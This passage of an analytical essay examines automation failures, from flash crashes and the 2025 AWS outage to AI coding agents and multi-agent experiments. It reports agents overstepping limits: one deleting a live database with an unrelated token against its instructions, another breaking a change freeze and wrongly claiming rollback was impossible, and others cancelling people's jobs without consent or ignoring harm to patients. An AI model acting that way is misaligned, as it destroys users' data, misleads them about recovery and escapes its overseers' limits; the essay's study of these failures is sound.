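They also found that a precaution that protects one firm can harm the market. Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 100 shares. If one withdraws because prices look strange, the others can still buy 900 shares, but if all ten follow the same rule, no buyers remain. Something like this happened in the flash crash. For some stocks, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while its direct feed to trading firms was almost on time. Many firms' programs stopped trading when the two did not match. The regulators' staff thought these stops were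 not a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers disagreed.

Stop orders carry a similar danger, because each limits one trader's loss but may lower the price for the next. Min and Borch therefore suggest that firms that are, in effect, paid to keep buying and selling should be required to do so in bad markets too. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires such firms in its derivatives market to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stricter rule would have to let a firm leave if its own system failed, and firms and regulators might disagree about when that had happened.

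Min and Borch chose Tyler Capital partly because it was unusually careful and open, so the case shows what a firm can do but is not evidence that most firms do the same. They also did not compare losses at careful and careless firms. Their argument about withdrawal is stronger because it depends on how the market works and does not require Tyler Capital to be typical.

### Has engineering lowered the risk?

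The optimistic view is that engineers can fix most of what went wrong. Lo argues that financial firms cannot give up technology and should demand improvements until it is so reliable that users hardly notice it. He also thinks markets are resilient in a way that aircraft are not, because traders profit from correcting a wrong price. Duffy listed other protections on the Chicago exchange, including a limit of 2,000 E-Mini contracts per order and a rule that rejects prices far from the current one. After the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in any major stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Later rules in the United States and Europe required stronger systems and controls.

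The 2010 crash and Knight's 2012 losses both give this view some support. Most share prices recovered within 20 minutes of the crash, and enforcing a limit that Knight already had on paper would have greatly reduced its losses. These are design faults with known remedies, as Leveson and colleagues would expect.

Firms can fail to use available remedies, though. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted its rule requiring brokers to control such risks. Knight reviewed its controls, concluded that they complied, and missed the fault in SMARS. After an earlier error in 2011 cost it nearly $7.5 million, the firm had fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The market for US government debt had a flash crash in October 2014, when prices rose and fell within twelve minutes for no apparent reason.

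Min and Borch cite estimates that about fourteen smaller flash crashes happen on an average trading day. This shows that markets often behave in ways nobody intended, but that most such episodes do little lasting harm. Lo wrote in 2017 that serious breakdowns seemed to be happening at an accelerating rate, and gave examples. Better engineering has removed some ways to fail, but it is harder to say whether it has lowered the total risk, because trading has also become faster and more connected.

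### AI agents as traders

AI agents already trade with real money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 accounts for agents at one retail broker, Robinhood, by September 2026. Since agents are slower than older algorithms, researchers now worry less about their speed than about how many will do the same thing at once.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between the price and the true value did not explain. If these leftover parts are independent, they mostly cancel out when many models trade. If they are correlated, some of the error remains however many there are:

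variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²,

where *N* is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's leftover part, and ρ is the average correlation between models. In their data σ² was 0.021 and the last term was 0.010. Ten models therefore have a variance of about 0.011, and a hundred still have about 0.010. With no correlation, a hundred would have 0.0002.

More capable models were more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so using several suppliers may help less than hoped. The result rests on 21 overlapping pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

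Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. When the information was sound, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. When every AI trader read commentary claiming that the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error in a market with only AI traders reached five to seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because the commentary was unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower value, whereas some traders in a real market would probably doubt it.

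Wang and Saxena found a similar problem with sudden news. Three models each sold everything they held after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided as these models did, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges now use did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. In a simulated crash the size of 2010's, with no fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed both effects. None of the 15 published designs they reviewed described a halt that worked without waiting for the model to answer.

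Whether a loss limit helps may depend on how it works. A limit that blocks new orders could have saved Knight, while one that sells everything when the price reaches a certain level could add to the spiral that Min and Borch describe.

Other simulations give mixed results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that AI traders may dampen price swings in some settings, but that one model earned higher profits with more volatility. *Agentic Trading* (2026) considers flash crashes caused by agents plausible but treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses. That seems right, because the results depend heavily on what the simulated agents read and who else is trading.

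Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is running simulations and studying how agents might affect trading. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, the bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person to approve every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026) reports a warning from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that agents may also move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. Each agent might sensibly protect its own customer, as trading firms protected themselves when they withdrew in 2010, but their combined withdrawals could drain a bank's deposits.

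These are warnings, not reports of crashes that agents have caused. But some firms may be no better prepared than Knight was. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

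## What cloud outages and AI agent incidents show about time to notice and undo

A trading firm can limit its losses by disconnecting a faulty system and investigating afterward, but a cloud provider that switches off a service also harms the businesses that rent computing and storage from it. Two recent failures, an outage at Amazon in October 2025 and an AI agent's deletion of a small company's database in April 2026, are useful cases because the people involved published the timings.

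### How redundant programs emptied an address record

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began late on October 19 in its Northern Virginia region and lasted until the following afternoon. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, lists Netflix, Starbucks and United Airlines among the companies affected, and mentions "smart" beds that stopped working. Conventional automation, not AI, caused the outage.

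Many AWS services keep data in a database service called DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up its numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep those addresses current. The Planner regularly draws up a new plan of addresses, and three copies of the Enactor put the latest plan into effect. One Enactor would be enough, but AWS runs three in separate locations in case one fails.

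In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard clarified some points that the company's report had left vague. The following sequence draws on both accounts.

1. The Enactors take turns by acquiring a lock. One of them failed to get it several times in a row and fell far behind.
2. That Enactor had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only before it started. By the time it could act, its plan was very old.
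3. A second Enactor finished applying a much newer plan and began its routine deletion of old ones.
4. The slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address record for the region became empty.

Normally the next plan would soon have filled the record again. But a feature meant to let staff return to an earlier plan prevented this. It required each update to save a link to the previously active plan, which no longer existed. The code could not handle a missing plan, so no Enactor could make any more updates.

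Staff knew at once that something was wrong. The team responsible received hundreds of alarms, and the one that pointed directly to the cause got lost among them. The records also had long, machine-generated names, which slowed down tired people trying to trace the fault. Engineers had found the source by 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes. Many of the repair tools relied on the Enactors, so engineers fixed some of the tools before restoring the record. They finished restoring it at 2:25 a.m., another hour and 47 minutes later, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes.

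The Three Mile Island crew spent nearly all its time on a wrong diagnosis, while AWS engineers spent about two-thirds of theirs on the repair, after they had diagnosed the problem correctly.

### Why the disruption lasted twelve more hours

AWS also rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. A management program holds a "lease" on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

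When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could complete them, and it put them back in the queue. Suppose such a program can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a backlog of 4,000, but with 20,000 most attempts expire while they wait, and the retries keep the queue full. Rudolph and Repenning's simulated crew collapsed in a similar way once unfinished work had slowed it down.

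AWS had no procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming requests and restart the management program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

That led to a backlog in the network settings that a new virtual server needs before it can communicate. From 6:21 a.m., these settings were arriving late. Another service, the Network Load Balancer, spreads traffic across servers, tests them regularly and removes any that fail. It tested new servers before their settings had arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed, and the service kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the testing, which triggered automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service.

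Monitoring systems detected this at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failovers, all the healthy capacity returned, and the connection errors stopped. The network settings caught up an hour later. Staff then gradually relaxed the limits on requests, and the main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., though some database clusters stayed impaired until early the next morning.

The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, and more than four-fifths of that came after engineers had fixed the original fault. Fixing it earlier would also have shortened the recovery, because fewer leases would have expired.

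### Switching automation off

AWS ran the same DNS software in every region, so the same fault could have emptied another region's record at any moment. Engineers did not yet understand exactly how it had happened, so they switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, finishing at 5:38 a.m., and left the existing addresses in place. DynamoDB adds capacity weeks or months before it needs it, so it could run without this automation for some time. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had a tested fix by October 22, and the automation was running again everywhere by October 28.

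As with a carrier launch, stopping was safe because AWS had designed its DNS system so that people could freeze it. Turning off the failovers was riskier, since a load balancer without them may keep sending traffic to equipment that really has failed. Engineers turned them back on at 2:09 p.m., soon after EC2 recovered.

AWS also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed tests trigger a failover. Suppose a service has ten servers and eight healthy ones fail a test by mistake. Without a limit, the remaining two have to carry all the traffic and will probably fail. If the load balancer may remove only three at first, seven stay in use and engineers have time to discover the mistake. The drawback is that if the eight servers really are broken, five of them stay in use.

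Hochstein, who also expects trouble from agents that respond first to outages, points out another drawback of the limit in *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025). The limit is more automation, and automation that removes a common kind of failure tends to introduce rarer and sometimes worse kinds. He doesn't object to the limit, but he also wants companies to invest in spare capacity, manual controls such as the switch engineers used at 9:36, and staff experienced enough to know when to use them.

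Figures from Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, are consistent with that pattern. He put availability at 99.84 percent over the previous year and 99.95 percent over five years, or about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five. One outage could therefore account for nearly all of the year's downtime. The figures don't include outages that automation prevented, so they can't show whether AWS would be more reliable with less automation.

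### Was the AWS outage a system accident?

The first phase comes close to Perrow's definition. Several parts interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and they could do so only because AWS had added spare Enactors for safety. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the same sequence. The team later used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to help build a mathematical model of the system. The model showed that the original design had been correct, but the program had drifted from that design in small details over the years.

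Gupta is less forgiving. He thinks the root cause was assuming that the program would run fast enough, which computer science students learn early not to do. The later phases were even less novel, since engineers have long known that retries need limits. In 2010 Facebook's servers tried to correct a faulty setting, flooded a group of databases with queries and kept retrying until staff had to shut down the whole site. In 2011 a routing mistake at AWS caused storage volumes to search for new backup space all at once, which overloaded the network and began an outage of at least three and a half days.

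Howard's account also suggests that the system was more tightly coupled than it needed to be. Most of the new plans dealt with extra capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have waited hours. With fewer plans, he said, the hidden fault would never have surfaced. His team is considering a slow route for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, though he worries that a fast route that isn't used daily might not work when needed. This combination of events was probably unforeseeable in practice, but designers had chosen the speed that made it possible, as Leveson and colleagues would expect.

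### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to Friday, April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day.

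The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it found login details that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his account. The agent deleted the volume that held the live database with a single command, which took nine seconds.

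The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned the agent afterward, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

Because the agent could choose its own next step, it had connected a test environment to the live service by a route that neither Crane nor Railway had anticipated.

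Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that someone who deleted a volume in the dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to undo it. The programming interface, which other software uses to send Railway commands, carried out the same deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. Users therefore had no time to reverse a deletion their agent made through that interface, even though people using the dashboard, who were more likely to hesitate before deleting a database, had two days.

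### Backups that only looked lost

Crane wrote that Railway kept its volume backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. He restarted the service from the latest copy he could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

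Abdelwahab said Railway had recovered all the data, although the deletion had made backups look unavailable on screen. The company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups.

The two accounts conflict mainly because they date from different days. On Saturday, Crane accurately described what he could see, but the loss was not permanent. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact on Sunday. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's post confirming the recovery.

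Some summaries still omit the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Thirty hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. Service had resumed on the old copy before he wrote it, and the full data returned only on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

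The reason for the two-day delay is less clear. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quoted a shocked reply, but he later said that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out. Cooper may not have realized until Sunday that the data was still missing. The technical recovery took half an hour at most, so most of the delay was spent reaching someone who knew about the off-site copies and could use them.

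Railway's main fix, described in its *Changelog #0288*, gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, as they already had for deletions made in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had nearly 48 hours left to undo the deletion.

### The two cases compared

| | AWS, October 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
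|---|---|---|
| Time available | None before customers lost access; about two and a half hours in which server leases gradually expired | Less than a day before Saturday's pickups; at least two days for the data |
| Time needed | 2 hours 37 minutes to restore the address record | About two days to recover the data, of which the technical work took at most 30 minutes |
| Restoration time | About 14 and a half hours for most services | About two days, with partial service on old data before then |

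Each failure had more than one deadline for recovery. PocketOS missed the first, because its data had not been restored when drivers were at the counter on Saturday morning, but met the second, because the off-site copies still existed on Sunday. The agent deleted the data too fast for anyone to stop it halfway, but its speed had little effect on whether anyone could reverse the deletion. That depended on an undo period, which was missing, and on copies that the agent's command had not destroyed.

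AWS engineers had the opposite difficulty. Customers could not get back the hours of service they lost, although nobody had to recover a deleted customer database. An undo period would not have helped much, because the Enactors' harmful step took effect at once, and delaying every address change would have slowed the emergency changes that the system also had to make.

PocketOS is also a poorer example of a system accident, because people knew about most of the weaknesses that combined in it. These included the stray token, its excessive permissions, the missing undo period and backups stored with the data. Railway had already built the undo period for its dashboard, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted its backups. The undo period did not cover the route through which the data was deleted, much as Knight Capital had a limit that it never connected to its trading system.

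Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one project or environment already existed, though he admitted that the page for creating them did not make this option clear. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database. A token for managing the live service's web addresses might not have protected it if the token could also delete that service's storage. Limiting tokens by the kind of action, as Crane proposed, would have allowed a token to manage those addresses without being able to delete storage.

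### A deletion that was easy to reverse

In July 2025, Fortune reported a similar incident at Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts the software its customers build. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

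The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work in this case, but he recovered the data himself. Replit later separated development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

This recovery was technically much easier than PocketOS's because Lemkin did not need the hosting company to find a hidden copy. The main obstacle was false information about whether recovery was possible, which Crane also faced when Railway's screen showed no recent backups. In both cases, people had more time than they thought, and someone who believed the data was gone might reasonably have stopped trying. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether the mistake can be undone, so its user needs a way to check the backups independently.

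These cases became known because they were dramatic and the owners of the affected systems wrote about them. Deletions that people reverse in a minute seldom make the news, so the published incidents probably make recovery look harder than it usually is. They also leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet. People notice within minutes when a live database is missing, but a few hundred wrong prices might stay in a database for months.

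### The November 2026 outages and the rush to patch

In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a cluster of outages in November 2026 that raised the question of whether AI was making such failures more common.

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including e-mail | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun to install over the summer |
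| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded US flights for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's music service and App Store | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott had problems in the same week. The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said the same. Microsoft added that neither AI nor agents caused its outage. A separate breach of an unclassified CIA system was a cyberattack. The companies gave few details, so outsiders cannot check much of this, but nothing published so far contradicts it.

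AI has an indirect connection to at least one of the outages. In October, researchers using AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and the authorities urged everyone to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly after being patched and that this was what happened at the NSA. His explanation is compatible with the agency's, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance, but it does not cover the other outages.

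Patching used to include an informal buffer. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that when he ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, his teams let new patches "bake in", waiting while other organizations found out whether the patches broke anything. He thinks waiting is now too risky for companies. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November alone, and attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days of the warning to patch immediately or go offline.

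The wait would not have prevented every outage on the list. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months, far longer than most companies would delay a security fix. But the wait in Goldstein's argument is a kind of slack that AI can remove even if no one gives an agent access to anything. Suppose other companies usually discover a bad patch within seven days, and attackers start to exploit the flaw after three. A company that waits the full week is exposed for four days, and one that installs the patch on the third day may be among the first to find out that it doesn't work. If AI shortens the attackers' three days to one, a company that waits the week is exposed for six days, and one that patches before the attacks start gives others two fewer days to find a fault.

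AI could also shorten the seven days by testing patches before companies install them. But Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. As long as that is true, AI leaves defenders with less time overall.

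## Do errors spread further when AI agents are connected?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working alone. Developers also run agents in groups, and people often worry that one agent's error will spread to the others before anyone notices. "Interconnected" can refer to three mechanisms, and Perrow's two properties apply differently to each.

| Mechanism | Closest idea in Perrow | Mainly concerns |
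|---|---|---|
| One agent's error becomes another agent's input | A fixed sequence with no delay between steps | Coupling |
| Agents built on the same model make the same mistake | Common-mode failure | Complexity |
| Agents compete for a resource or use it up | Little slack in supplies, and one component serving many users | Both |

A chain of agents can be as linear as an assembly line. If a wrong figure passes from the first agent to the fifth, anyone who reads the log can trace it, so the danger depends mostly on how soon the last agent acts. Agents on the same model can fail together without exchanging messages, and the departments that use them may not know that their agents share a flaw. A shared budget provides slack, but one person's agent can use it up and disrupt a stranger's work.

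### Why a team checked less than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it into eight parts for eight coding agents, which could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

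The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that met the first goal had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

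Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The pattern changed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17, so the gap did not consistently grow with capability. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how the same model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

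To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. On Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than the single agent. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 when the researchers controlled for these three behaviors. This is good evidence for what they call diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove the cause, and the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended. In the news task, the link between these behaviors and the results was weaker and appeared consistently for only one model.

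Here, eight agents could each finish their part as instructed and still produce an unsafe program, without any error spreading between them. Similarly, the parts of the Mars Polar Lander each worked but together caused it to crash.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told them to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat on two models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level on every model. In the news task, it nearly did so on every model except Opus 4.6, where teams stayed 8 points behind.

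Shared responsibility failed among the agents, though it worked on aircraft carriers, where any sailor could stop operations. One reason may be that a coder agent that never runs the whole program can't see dangers outside its own job the way a sailor on deck can.

### Agents that share a budget, a calendar or an order

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' study shared a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people but drew on the same scarce resource. In 77 scenarios, it compared one coordinator agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. The averages below are for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could message each other.

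| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Testing machines before a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

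In one budget scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units in which models process text, but the budget was 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. Fewer agents acted in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents (about 2.6) acted in teams of four, but only 10 percent (about 1.6) did in teams of sixteen, although the two team sizes used different scenarios.

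Agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a measure of total output would not show the harm to the people affected.

The clearest case of tight coupling came from a fourth setting, in which agents arranged a group's food order or trip. One user made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. In at least 94 percent of completed runs, the agent that placed the order either was sent the request or already had it. But the request was available to that agent when it committed in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, depending on the model. Agents with the request available honored it 56 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 percent for the others.

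The agent could have delayed the order briefly, but nothing required it to. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent of unchanged reruns. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47 percent succeeded, almost the same as with no change. A lead helped in the sepsis task because nobody was checking the whole program, but here the problem was timing, and a lead could also place the order too early.

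More communication did not always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time when their agents could not message each other and about 70 percent of the time when they could. Agents without messaging could still read shared notes about the patients.

### Agents that make the same mistake

Identical agents can mismanage a resource because they all make the same choice. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to choose between two services, A and B. They had the same instructions and couldn't see each other's choices. A shared record showed that A, which had been down, had just completed a job. Every agent running the model Haiku then chose A, leaving B idle.

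The published figures are consistent with a capacity of six jobs at A and two at B. If so, the nine agents, which all chose A, would have completed six jobs when eight were possible. If each had instead chosen A at random with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Choosing A was reasonable for any one agent, but people would probably have differed enough in their choices for someone to try B.

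As the trading experiments suggested, using different models may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

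These percentages measure how alike models' errors are once both have failed. How often both fail matters more to someone who uses one model as a backup for another, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The inclusion of weaker models partly explains the vote's poor result, but failing models also chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

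AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be about 53 percent. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research, and one of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old.

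### What happens to an error along a chain

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how far a planted error spreads. Using three Qwen models, they built six kinds of agent team, including a simple chain, a debate and a vote, and asked the teams questions that required facts from several documents. In some runs they gave a false statement to one agent, and in others they put it in the material that all the agents received.

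A false statement given to one agent reduced the teams' accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the shared material reduced it by 16 to 27 points. The other agents offset most of the effect of an isolated error, but they had no independent source to correct a shared one. The same false document would presumably have misled a single agent too, so the larger loss can't be attributed simply to connecting agents.

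Where an error occurs in the chain also matters. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works from it and a critic revises the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure in this chain, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

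Connecting agents can also make a fault harder to locate, because every agent after the faulty one may produce bad output too. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, choosing the agent with the largest local change identified the disabled one 43 percent of the time. A method that accounted for what each agent had inherited from earlier ones did so 77 percent of the time. Repairing the wrong agent wastes time, so even a linear chain can lengthen recovery.

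Some writers summarize the danger as an amplification factor, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. Such numbers need care. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each has a 2 percent chance of error, and any error spoils the result. The chance of failure is

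1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent,

about nine times one agent's rate. But one agent that did all ten parts would run the same risk, so the factor of nine comes from the length of the job and not from the connections. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with equal computing budgets, and its measure of error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

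### When another agent catches the error

Backups can themselves cause accidents, as Perrow objected, but not every extra agent does harm. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams with a safety lead and a written specification also caught somewhat more sepsis cases on average than a single agent without extra safety instructions.

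A checker can also spoil correct work. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the checker repairs, and *h* the share of correct answers that it ruins, the checker improves accuracy only if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

Suppose a checker repairs 30 percent of wrong answers and ruins 2 percent of correct ones. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, it repairs 3 in every 100 answers and ruins 1.8. If only 5 percent are wrong, it repairs 1.5 and ruins 1.9, so the team would do better without it. As agents become more accurate, a careless checker becomes more likely to do net harm.

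The experiments suggest that a checker is most useful when it can see the whole result, has information the first agent lacked, and is allowed to fix errors before anyone acts on them. Outside evidence matters especially when the checker runs on the same model as the first agent. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's paper on its own product, describes a planner that inspects each result before the next step. The planner changed its plan on about 38 percent of tasks, mostly because a source had failed. This is weak evidence that it would catch plausible wrong answers, which are much harder to notice than a failed source.

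### What reviews of the field mean by strong coupling

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists "strong coupling" among 17 risks. The paper uses the term for agents that are so close, similar and reliant on each other that they "may amplify errors or develop negative patterns". Perrow would have called the similarity a common-mode problem. The paper's definition includes fast propagation but not slack or the chance to delay a step, so people could still have a week to reverse decisions made by strongly coupled agents.

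The evidence for the risks in this and other reviews varies a good deal.

| Risk | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents mismanage a shared resource | Observed in simulations; in one that Darius and colleagues cite, the best of 15 models had a survival rate below 54% |
| Agents misunderstand each other | Observed; Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of multi-agent failures to it |
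| Agents agree on the same wrong answer | Observed in tests of shared errors and of conformity |
| A small group of agents steers a larger one | Observed in a simulated naming game |
| A small error grows at each step of a chain | Errors persist in experiments; steady growth is mostly conjecture |
| Strong coupling spreads harmful behavior | Inferred from research on how social norms spread |
| Agents abandon a system they distrust | Conjectured from a welfare scenario |

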